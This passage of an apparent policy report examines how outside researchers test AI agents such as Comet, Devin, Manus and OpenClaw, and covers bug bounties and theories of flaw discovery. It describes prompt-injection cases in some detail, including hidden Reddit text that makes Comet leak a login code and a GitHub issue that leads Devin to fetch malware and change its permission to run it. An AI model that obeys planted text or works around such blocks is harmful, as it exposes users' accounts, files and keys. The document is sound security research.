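A small pilot is unlikely to encounter rare attacks. Suppose one user in 10,000 encounters a certain kind of attack each month. In a pilot with 1,000 users, there is a 90% chance that nobody encounters it that month. Among a million users, about 100 would encounter it. Even if a volunteer's agent is attacked, the developer learns nothing unless someone notices. Screening tools are most likely to miss an unfamiliar attack, and the user may see only a finished task.

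Anthropic's volunteers were also unusual in that they paid at least $100 a month for an AI subscription. Anthropic had advised them to keep the agent away from sensitive sites. The more closely they followed that advice, the safer the pilot was, but the less Anthropic could learn about how the agent would behave on a hospital's booking system or a company's payroll site. Later customers use such sites whether or not the developer recommends it.

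An attacker who finds a good method during a pilot may do better to save it for the public release. As the earlier worked example showed, an attack on 1,000 users may not earn back the price of a subscription. A developer that notices the attack can also train the next version to resist it. No published evidence shows that anyone held back an attack with Claude in Chrome or Operator, but a pilot's records would not reveal an attacker who was waiting.

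## What outside researchers found in restricted agents, and what it cost them

Outside researchers test for problems that a developer's own tests leave out, but they need access to the agent. In 2025, they found weaknesses in three agents that few people could use at the time. Comet cost $200 a month, Devin cost $500, and Manus required an invitation.

### Comet

Perplexity launched its Comet browser on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to its $200 plan and some people from a waiting list, which had grown to millions by October, according to PPC Land. On 25 July, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a serious flaw to Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, explains that Brave's staff found the flaw while comparing their own planned agent with existing ones. It doesn't say whether Brave paid for access or came off the waiting list. Either way, $200 is a small expense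 for a company with nearly 100 million users.

When a user asked Comet to summarize a web page, it gave its model part of the page without separating that text from the user's request. Brave demonstrated the danger by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. When the user asked for a summary, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. An attacker who saw the reply could take over the Perplexity account.

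Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July. Brave retested the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then tested again and found Perplexity still didn't fully protect against this kind of attack.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a second flaw that Brave reported on 1 October. Comet could follow instructions in a screenshot that were too faint for the user to see. Perplexity made the browser free on 2 October, so the flaw probably reached the public unfixed. Brave's team could only guess how Comet read the faint text, because that part of the code is private.

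Zenity, a security firm, reported more flaws on 22 October, when anyone could download Comet. A malicious calendar entry could make the agent open files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* reports that Perplexity's fix in January 2026 was inadequate and that more patches followed in February. Perplexity's first attempt at a fix was therefore inadequate both when Comet cost $200 and when it was free.

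Outside reports mattered more because Perplexity published little about its own testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no documented testing by third parties. Perplexity had published research on defences against planted instructions, but no results for Comet.

### Devin

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, paid $500 for 30 days with the programming agent Devin. In *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, he describes planting text in a GitHub issue, a page where programmers discuss a fault, and asking Devin to look into it. The text mentioned a support tool and linked to a website that Rehberger controlled, and Devin followed the link.

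Devin downloaded a malicious program there and tried to run it. The attempt failed because the file lacked permission to run, so Devin changed the permission and tried again. Rehberger then had remote control of Devin's machine and access to any passwords and keys stored on it.

Rehberger found that attacks often worked on the first try once an agent had reached the attacker's website. A criminal might therefore have needed very little testing, and could perhaps have avoided the $500 fee.

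He reported the flaw on 6 April 2025. Cognition, which makes Devin, acknowledged the report a few days later but did not answer his questions about a fix or a joint publication date. He published his findings in August, more than 120 days after his report. By then Cognition had introduced a cheaper plan.

A researcher who wants to check that a flaw has been fixed may also have to keep paying the fee, while a criminal can cancel the subscription as soon as the attack works. Unless Rehberger renewed his access, it ran out by early May, and he would have had to pay again to check whether Cognition had changed anything. Checking can take several rounds, as it did for Brave, which tested Comet at least three more times after its first report.

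Fees also add up for people who study many products. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists the 29 posts that Rehberger published that August, which cover about 15 named products. Three of the posts are about Devin. If each product had cost $500, access alone would have cost about $7,500.

### Manus

In March 2025, a user of the invitation-only Manus preview got the code running in the agent's sandbox, the isolated computer where it carries out tasks, by asking the agent for it. The files indicated that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, had 29 tools and used an open-source program called Browser Use, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025).

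Yichao Ji, the company's chief scientist, confirmed the basic design. He said the code was only lightly disguised and existed only to receive commands from the agents. He also said that users talk to just one of several agents inside Manus, and that agent cannot see the others' instructions. When people try to extract those instructions, he said, the answers are usually made up.

The files were useful to anyone planning an attack because they named the agent's model and tools. Anthropic sold Claude separately, so an attacker could practise on the model without one of the resellers' expensive invitations. Ji did not treat the episode as a security flaw, and nobody hijacked another user's agent.

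Rehberger described a hijacking of Manus in his August series, three months after the company opened registration to everyone. Planted text made the agent expose the code editor on its machine to the internet.

### Studies of several products

Roesner and Kohlbrenner needed little more than accounts and a few simple web pages to compare seven browser agents. One page stated that Alice likes cats and contained a frame from another site stating that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the other site's content.

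Free accounts were too limited to test all seven agents, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to subscribe to the services behind ChatGPT Atlas, Claude's Chrome extension, Comet and Gemini in Chrome. Only these four could read frames from other sites, which might let an attacker steal data from those sites. A student with only free accounts could have tested the other three, from Brave, Microsoft and Firefox, but would have missed the four with this weakness.

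The overlap may exist because developers tend to charge for an agent's most powerful features, such as acting on web pages, which also give attackers the most opportunities. The three less capable agents had stronger security at the time of the tests, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner's guide for users. Paywalls may therefore keep researchers from testing the agents that most need it.

The two researchers reported their findings to all seven companies at least 60 days before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft, which had partly funded the work, sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete attack. The paper says that Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied, but a later University of Washington news item says that Perplexity declined the report. In the same news item, Kohlbrenner said that "browser agents aren't ready for the public".

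Wang and colleagues, too, only had to use the products normally to measure how often five browser agents carried data between sites. But to test a repair, they needed code they could change, so they built one into BrowserOS, an open-source browser. The repair labels each piece of data with the site it came from and prompts the user before the agent writes that data to a different site. In their tests, it stopped every unauthorised transfer and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%.

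Some research needs source code from the start. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined how the parts of an agent communicate inside the browser. They studied two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, because the analysis is much harder on a closed browser. They also tested seven Chrome extensions, the most popular of which had 6 million users.

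All nine products had the same kind of weakness. Browsers isolate the software that displays a web page, so that a malicious page cannot affect anything else. An attacker who took over that software through an ordinary browser bug could forge a message that seemed to come from the user, and the agent would act on it. The attacker could also read stored data such as past conversations.

BrowserOS fixed the problems the team had reported, but the other developers had not responded when the paper went to press. BrowserOS then redesigned how it handles requests, and Lee and colleagues found that a similar attack worked on the new version without needing a browser bug.

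A $200 Comet subscription doesn't include the source code, so buying one would not have let the team do the same analysis. The study therefore shows only that the team could check the open browsers, not whether the closed ones are safer.

Zenity needed only the finished products for its later work, which covered Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. In one attack, a user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, and hidden text in one of them led to the theft of the inbox. In another, a planted comment on X made Atlas send phishing messages to everyone in the user's WhatsApp contacts.

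Zenity reported the flaws to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report. Anthropic classed Zenity's reports as "informative", a label that bounty platforms use for findings that need no immediate action. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August 2026 that the flaws remained unpatched. The article gives no success rates and doesn't say whether Zenity tried the attacks on Anthropic's newest models, which resisted every attack in the company's older test.

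### What a report earns

Some developers pay for reports like these through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reporting flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 ordinary security flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, when it launched a second bounty that explicitly covers hijacked agents.

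OpenAI's new bounty pays only for attacks that work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum of $7,500 for serious flaws submitted with clear recommendations. OpenAI also will not pay for suggestions that amount to general product improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. That rule could exclude a design weakness that a developer can fix only by rebuilding the agent.

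The 50% rule makes sense for staff who have to reproduce an attack before they can fix it, but criminals can profit from much less reliable attacks. The US government team's attack on ChatGPT agent, which worked about half the time, would barely qualify. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on a product with a million users. If, as assumed earlier, one user in a thousand encounters the text and each success brings in $500, a criminal would make $100,000, but a researcher who reported the attack would not be eligible for a reward.

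Google offers more, paying up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for an attack that makes one of its main products take a harmful action. Attacks that steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000. Planted text that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home would qualify for a reward, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. The programming agent Jules is also eligible, and Google had paid over $430,000 in total for AI flaws, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

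Anthropic's rules are less clear. Its main bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code but excludes problems with what a model says, such as jailbreaks. A hijacking is hard to classify under that rule because it begins with the model's response to a text and ends with software carrying out an action. However, Anthropic lists a bug bounty among its tests for prompt injection and has paid for at least one prompt injection report.

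Aonan Guan, a researcher, reported hijackings of three programming tools that read material on GitHub. The attacks could steal the secret keys that give access to a company's code and services. The disclosed payments for the reports were small. Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

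All three companies that publish rules on jailbreaks exclude them from their general bounties. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that Google does so because a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who tries it. Some jailbreaks still earn money through other programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites reports of techniques that reliably bypass its safeguards whatever the request, and OpenAI runs occasional private programmes.

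For each payment, the table shows how likely a researcher must be to earn it for the expected reward to cover the price of access. The two lowest payments each come from a single known case, and the others are maximums. The calculation excludes the researcher's time.

| Payment for a hijacking | Chance needed at $20 | At $200 | At $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Anthropic, one case) | 20% | Cannot cover it | Cannot cover it |
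| $500 (GitHub, one case) | 4% | 40% | 100% |
| $7,500 (OpenAI, maximum) | 0.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| $20,000 (Google, maximum before bonuses) | 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% |

Neither Brave nor Rehberger mentions any payment from Perplexity or Cognition, so both probably had other reasons for doing the work, such as publicity or professional interest.

### Permission to test

Testing an agent's security can break the developer's terms of service, because the tester deliberately makes the product misbehave. Many bounties therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

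OpenAI requires researchers to use only accounts they own as "victims" in tests and to put no real person's account at risk. Researchers who test an agent's connections to outside tools must also follow those tools' terms. Hijackings often pass through another company's service, as Brave's did through Reddit and Gmail, so permission from the agent's developer may not be enough.

An ordinary safe harbour may also fit AI research badly, because companies designed them for people who look for ways into computer systems. Someone who hijacks their own agent with a web page may not have broken into anything, but may still have violated the model's usage rules.

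Anthropic (2026) closed an older reporting programme in May 2026 and directed researchers to its bounty. The programme's record on HackerOne, which hosted it, shows that the platform's general safe harbour applied. The entry for a separate AI safe harbour is blank, though that doesn't mean Anthropic would have taken legal action against anyone. Anthropic's bounty rules give the company the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith, which may worry people without a lawyer.

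Neither Brave nor Rehberger reports having an account closed or receiving a legal threat. Roesner and Kohlbrenner kept the risk low by using their own accounts, invented data and manual tests at the pace of normal browsing. Someone who ran thousands of automated attacks would look much more like a criminal to the developer. Published cases are a poor guide to how often developers ban testers, because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study has less to publish.

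### An agent that anyone could attack

In February 2026, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval connected his OpenClaw agent to an email address, posted the address on the forum Hacker News and invited strangers to try to make the agent reveal a secret file. Contestants needed no account with the agent's developer. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that 1,600 senders wrote about 4,000 emails in three days, and none got the secret.

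By June, 6,000 attempts on the "hackmyclaw" challenge had still produced no leak, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026). The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks on the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 leaks.

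The challenge was harder for attackers for reasons that had little to do with the model. Gray Swan's contestants could watch the agent respond and revise their text. Irarrázaval couldn't afford to have his assistant answer every email, so most people sent a single message and learned little when it failed. He wrote that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous.

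The volume of attacks also changed the assistant's behavior. After a few hundred, it started to skip messages that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that it was probably the target of a coordinated security exercise. An ordinary user's agent might receive one malicious email among hundreds of normal ones.

The same model did much worse in the test VentureBeat reported, where it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards. Willison sees the challenge as a sign that developers' training against these attacks is working, but still advises against using an agent where a hijacking could do irreversible harm.

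Hackmyclaw suggests that opening an agent to a crowd doesn't necessarily lead to a quick break-in if the model is robust and the crowd can't easily rehearse. Contestants could have practised on their own copy of OpenClaw running the same model, but most seem not to have bothered.

Attackers could take part for free, so the owner paid the model fees, which had reached $500 by June, or about 8 cents per attempt. Rehberger spent the same amount on Devin. Google also suspended the assistant's email account for three days because the volume of messages triggered its fraud detection. An honest test can therefore get an account suspended even when nobody has complained.

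### The researchers who stayed away

The outside researchers who found flaws in restricted agents were unusually well placed to get into them. Brave was developing a competing product. Rehberger already had software for controlling a hijacked machine. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are university professors, and Zenity sells security products.

For researchers like these, the developer's response was a bigger obstacle than the price. Brave found the first flaw in Comet within 16 days of the launch, but 26 days after Brave reported it, Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed it. Rehberger could buy access to Devin immediately, but he waited four months for an answer and never got one.

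We can't tell from the published cases how many other researchers gave up when they saw the price. Contests with free entry attract many people. Microsoft's drew 621 registrations with a $10,000 prize fund, according to its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025). But entering a contest takes less effort than investigating a product, and many entrants would not have found a serious flaw in Devin even with a free account.

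If skill is as concentrated among researchers as it was among Gray Swan's contestants, turning away hundreds of casual testers with a fee might have little effect on what gets found, but losing a talented student could leave a serious flaw undiscovered for months.

Developers and bounty platforms could measure this better than outsiders. They know how many valid reports arrived each month before and after a product became cheaper, and how many came from people reporting for the first time. They would have to account for growth in users and publicity, since a popular product attracts more researchers whatever its price.

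The history of Claude in Chrome suggests that invitation-only access may keep out even well-funded teams. LayerX reported its puzzle attack to five other companies in October 2025, when only people admitted through the pilot and its waiting list could use Anthropic's agent. It told Anthropic in late January 2026, after the agent had opened to every paid plan. Zenity's reports and the University of Washington tests also came after the agent opened to all Max subscribers in November. But LayerX may have tested Claude later for reasons unrelated to access, and pilot users may have reported flaws privately.

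## Whether more searching leaves fewer flaws to exploit

The case for letting outsiders test an agent rests partly on the assumption that each flaw they report leaves one fewer for attackers. Software engineers have argued over this assumption for decades, mostly in disputes about whether to publish source code.

Supporters of openness draw on a rule from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knew how the cipher worked, so that its security depended only on a secret key, which users can change. Applied to agents, Kerckhoffs's principle means judging a product as if attackers already knew its model, instructions and filters. But an agent has no equivalent of the key, because an attacker who knows none of its secrets can still hijack it with the right text.

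In 1998, the programmer Eric Raymond made the "many eyes" claim that if enough people look at a program, every bug will be easy for one of them to spot. Opponents reply that attackers can look for bugs too. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

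### The symmetry argument

Suppose that a program contains many bugs and that each hour of testing has a small chance Eᵢ of exposing bug i. After t hours, the chance that nobody has found bug i is exp(−Eᵢt), where exp is the exponential function. If testers fix every bug they find, the rate at which further searching exposes bugs is

E(t) = Σ Eᵢ exp(−Eᵢt)

The sum covers all the bugs the program started with. (Anderson's main text leaves out the first Eᵢ, but the appendix includes it.) After t hours, testers have removed most of the bugs that take much less than t hours to find, and those that take much longer hardly ever turn up. Most of the sum therefore comes from bugs that take about t hours to find. If the program began with about as many bugs that take 10 to 100 hours to find as bugs that take 100 to 1,000, and so on up the scale, the sum simplifies to

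E(t) ≈ K/t

K is a constant that measures how buggy the program was at the start. Doubling the total testing time halves the rate at which anyone finds the next bug.

Now suppose that nobody can read the source code, and that every bug therefore takes λ times as long to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. Each Eᵢ becomes Eᵢ/λ, and the rate is

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

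Testers have removed fewer bugs, but the remaining ones are harder to find by the same factor, so the attacker is no better or worse off.

The table works this out for K = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing.

| Who can read the code | Attacker's average search for one flaw |
|---|---|
| Testers and attacker | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 50,000 hours |
| Attacker only | 2,000 hours |

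Secrecy helps when the developer's testers can see the code and attackers cannot. Anderson expects this advantage to fade in a mass-market product, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the code soon do more testing than a few dozen insiders with it. If the code then leaks, an attacker who has it gains an advantage over everyone who tested without it.

By the same reasoning, a paywall makes the product safer if it hinders attackers while the developer's staff test freely. If outsiders do most of the testing and the fee hinders them as much as attackers, it makes no difference in the long run. The earlier break-even calculations suggest that a fee hinders researchers more than criminals once a product has many users.

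### Conditions that break the symmetry

Anderson's result holds only if there are enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, the bugs are independent of one another, testers find them at random, and the developer fixes each one immediately. Real products depart from these conditions in ways that can favour either side.

Developers often delay fixes. Anderson cites a study of mainframe software in which IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Releasing code to more testers can also, at first, produce more reports than the developer's staff can handle.

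Bugs can be related, so one discovery can lead to many. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry examined the processors that protect bank customers' PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value as a protection.

Testers also differ in motivation. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and worked hard to break the encryption. Paid evaluators are often much less persistent. Programmers may also write more carefully when they know strangers will read their code, which would lower K. Anderson suspects such differences helped Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, and so should have had far more testing, but each system had about fifty reported flaws a year.

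The number and rarity of the bugs may matter most. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find any one of them. A defender who spends a million hours removes about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the one a particular attacker found is only 0.1%. The defender's work lengthens the next attacker's search from 1,000 hours to about 1,001.

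### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that real software was different. He studied two closed operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If searching used up the flaws, people should have reported fewer as each release aged. His regressions showed no significant decline in any of the four.

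Rescorla also pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs. Pooling exaggerates any decline, because recent programs have not existed long enough to have old flaws. Even so, people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

If searching barely shrinks the supply of flaws, an attacker would probably never have found the one that a researcher reports. Publishing the flaw along with a fix may even do harm, because it shows attackers how to break into machines that do not yet have the fix. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort spent on finding flaws. This conclusion applied mainly to new examples of known kinds of flaw, and he accepted that research into new kinds, or into defences, could be worthwhile.

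Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter suspected that Rescorla's data were too poor to reveal a decline, because his database did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. In *Milk or Wine*, they dated each flaw themselves, using the source code and change history of OpenBSD, a security-focused open-source operating system. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

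Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the study, using the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data acceptably. They had no measure of how many people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that OpenBSD and Firefox both became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

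Searching therefore does seem to leave fewer flaws in some programs, but the decline is slow. Half of the flaws found in OpenBSD's original code took more than 2.6 years to find. OpenBSD was also a favourable case, because at least 61% of the code in the last version studied had not changed since the first. Agents change much faster. Claude in Chrome gained several abilities during its pilot, and new features can add flaws faster than testers remove old ones.

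### How often two people find the same flaw

A more direct test of whether researchers leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit is how often two people independently find the same flaw. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment checked whom Microsoft had credited for flaws it patched from 2002 to 2004. Before the patch, at least two people had independently reported 14 (7.7%) of the 182 flaws with a named finder. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and a second finder usually had only a few months to report the flaw.

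*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% had been discovered independently by more than one party. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android, Google's phone software. An earlier version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, but some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records turned out to be automatic entries from Google's testing system or repeat reports by one person.

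Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, got lower figures from a private collection of flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. Within a year, 5.7% became public through independent discovery, and under 1% did within 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Over the 14 years the collection covers, the share was 40%. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND could count only discoveries that became public, The Intercept (2017) reports. If a foreign government had found the same flaw and kept quiet, RAND would have missed that discovery.

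The studies disagree partly because they cover different flaws. People who report bugs to Google often examine the same new code with similar tools, while a group that collects secret flaws has good reason to prefer ones that others will miss. Still, on any of these estimates, other people would have found only a minority of the flaws that researchers get fixed, perhaps 6 to 22 of every 100 within the periods studied, and only some of those people would have been attackers.

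Different people may be more likely to find the same flaw in agents than in other software. Ozment expects more rediscovery when a product is new, when its security depends on a small part of the code, when someone has just discovered a new kind of attack, and when everyone uses similar tools. Much of this was true of browser agents in 2025 and 2026. Trail of Bits, the University of Washington researchers and Wang's team each found that such agents could carry data between websites that ordinary browsers keep apart. LayerX told Anthropic that Anthropic's extension accepted commands without checking who had sent them, and Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem. These examples don't establish how often rediscovery happens, but they suggest that an outsider's report on an agent is more likely than usual to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found.

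### When the flaw has endless wordings

The unchecked commands in Anthropic's extension were an ordinary code flaw, which a complete fix removes permanently. But blocking the text of one successful prompt injection leaves many other ways to exploit the same weakness.

In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers and attributed such hijackings to a failure in how the system assigns trust, not to a local bug. An agent decides what to do partly from text it reads while working, so no limited set of tests before release can rule out unsafe behaviour. They also found that researchers had made more progress on attacks and benchmarks than on controls for agents in use, such as ways to withdraw an agent's permissions, so more searching has evidently not led automatically to better designs.

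In the Gray Swan contest, successful attacks rose roughly in a straight line with attempts. If people had been finding and fixing a limited stock of flaws, as in Anderson's model, the line should have flattened. But Dziemian and colleagues did not retrain the models during the contest, so the results do not show whether repairs work. They also removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as a new success. One contestant's 63 nearly identical texts may all have exploited a single weakness. The straight line does show that a developer who only blocked each successful text would never finish.

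Developers use successful attacks to train later models, and some of this training also helps those models resist new attacks. Even without added safeguards, Claude Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's harder test of August 2026. Anthropic uses attacks from both its own systems and outsiders, so the published figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from public testing.

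The value of public testing also depends on who receives the results. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the complete set only to British and American government institutes. The 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 were the most likely to work on other companies' models, but Anthropic was the only developer to receive them under this arrangement. Other developers can ask Gray Swan to test their models against the full set. They can learn how vulnerable their models are this way, but they get less to train on.

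Outside research can also lead to designs that stop a whole class of attacks. Ariel Waissbein of Core Security argued, in an email that Rescorla (2004) answered on a mailing list, that for ordinary software the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and develops general solutions. Anderson gives the example of stack overflows, in which too much input overwrites part of a program's memory. Attackers benefited first, because they could test many programs for the same mistake. Defenders then built tools to catch such mistakes or make them harder to exploit.

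For agents, the repair that Wang's team built into an open-source browser helps limit the harm from remaining flaws, because it controls where data may go regardless of how the attacker worded the planted text. Most of this benefit would not show up in a count of known flaws. Ozment and Schechter make the same point about OpenBSD, whose developers added memory protections that made the remaining flaws less serious without reducing their number.

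### AI bug-finders

Language models have made ordinary code flaws much easier to find, especially in code that anyone can read. Maintainers can use these models to search their code, as OpenAI did with the Linux kernel, but attackers with access to a capable model can search it too.

Anderson's formula shows why this can be dangerous even if both sides have the same tools. In the example above, an attacker needs 10,000 hours to find a flaw after 10,000 hours of testing. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the attacker's search immediately drops to 1,000 hours. It returns to 10,000 only after defenders search for another 9,000 hours with the new tools and fix everything they find. Giving defenders the tools first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, lets them do some of that work before attackers speed up.

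In practice, fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. Volunteer maintainers of open-source projects fell far behind on the reports Anthropic sent them in the spring of 2026, but Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which is also open source. The number of people available to write fixes seems to matter more than whether the code is public.

AI may also make rediscovery more common, because many people now search with the same few models. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified faulty code behind four of the six flaws later fixed in one release of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. Weaker models could also identify the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Claude Fable 5. These cases are too few to give a rate, but if rediscovery is now well above the 6% to 22% found in the older studies, Rescorla's objection is weaker. Researchers' reports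 would more often remove flaws that attackers were about to find, and slow fixes would be more dangerous.

When searching for flaws takes few resources, the maintainers of a small open-source project have a reason to close their code. If AI speeds up reading code more than it speeds up testing software without seeing its code, λ rises, and so does the maintainers' advantage from being the only ones who can read the code. Closing the code also hides recent changes, where experienced testers expect to find most bugs.

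However, maintainers who close a project's code cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. If the project changes as slowly as OpenBSD did, an attacker could search an old copy years later and still be reading most of the current code. Closing the code also shuts out volunteers who might have searched new versions and written fixes. The maintainers would then have to do that work themselves, and a team already struggling to fix reported flaws may not have time to look for more.

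Closing an agent's code mainly hides mistakes in the software around the model, but many planted instructions work without exploiting those mistakes.

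## Open-source agents and their add-on marketplaces

The best-known open-source agent is OpenClaw, a personal assistant created by Peter Steinberger. In early 2026, almost anyone could read its code, run it, and publish add-ons for it. By mid-February, researchers had found serious flaws in the program, tens of thousands of copies exposed to the internet, and more than a thousand malicious add-ons.

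### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is self-hosted, meaning users install and maintain it on their own computer or a rented server. Its central program, the gateway, runs all the time and connects the agent to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. When the owner sends a message, the gateway adds the chat history, the agent's stored memory and a list of available tools, then passes everything to a language model. The owner chooses the model, which may run on the same machine or on the servers of a company such as Anthropic.

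The tools can run system commands, control a browser and change files. Eykholt and colleagues analysed the code in February 2026 and found that OpenClaw typically has the same privileges as the person who installed it. Someone who hijacks the agent can therefore do almost anything the owner could, and might even change OpenClaw's settings to switch off its protections. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents by their design, reports that OpenClaw kept passwords and keys in unencrypted files. OpenClaw also loaded its memory files each time it started, so an attacker who altered them could keep influencing the agent after a restart.

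Owners can extend the agent with skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with small programs the agent can run. OpenClaw users get most of their skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Because the owner has installed the skill, a malicious one doesn't have to make the model obey a stranger, as a malicious web page does. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a single approval gives a skill lasting authority. How well a model resists planted text is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is with a malicious skill.

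### Flaws in the gateway

The most widely reported flaw in OpenClaw is listed in the public catalogue of known software flaws as CVE-2026-25253. If the owner clicked an attacker's link, the attacker could steal the token that authorises a user to command the agent and then take over the agent, even if the gateway accepted connections only from the owner's computer. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 and reports that the developers fixed it in the version of 29 January 2026.

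Attackers could exploit another flaw, ClawJacked, if the owner visited a malicious website, even without clicking a special link. A script on the page could connect to the gateway through the browser and guess the password repeatedly. The developers released a fix within 24 hours of the flaw being reported, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*.

In both attacks, the gateway placed too much trust in connections from the owner's machine, and a web page in the owner's browser could make such a connection. Neither attack depended on manipulating the model, so a more robust model would not have prevented them.

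On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counts 1,309 reports of possible security flaws on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they published 14. Steinberger writes that many of the invalid reports described intended behaviour, such as the agent running commands.

The maintainers made these judgements themselves, and the result depends on what they expect the product to protect against. Steinberger says OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent. If an owner lets other people message the agent and one of them misuses its tools, the maintainers regard this as expected behaviour. A company whose staff share an agent might well consider it a flaw.

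*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives a different total of over 100 entries in the public catalogue, five of them critical and 41 of high severity. Neither figure can show whether OpenClaw has more flaws than Comet or Manus, because the makers of those products publish no similar list. OpenClaw also attracts more attention than most software. Steinberger calls each catalogue entry a "career trophy" for the finder, and the security firm AISLE has advertised itself as the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures.

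### Counting exposed installations

An OpenClaw gateway is safest when it can't be reached from the internet, but many owners exposed theirs. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found 4,765 installations. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly opened unprotected control panels and obtained private conversations and the keys to people's Anthropic, Telegram and Slack accounts.

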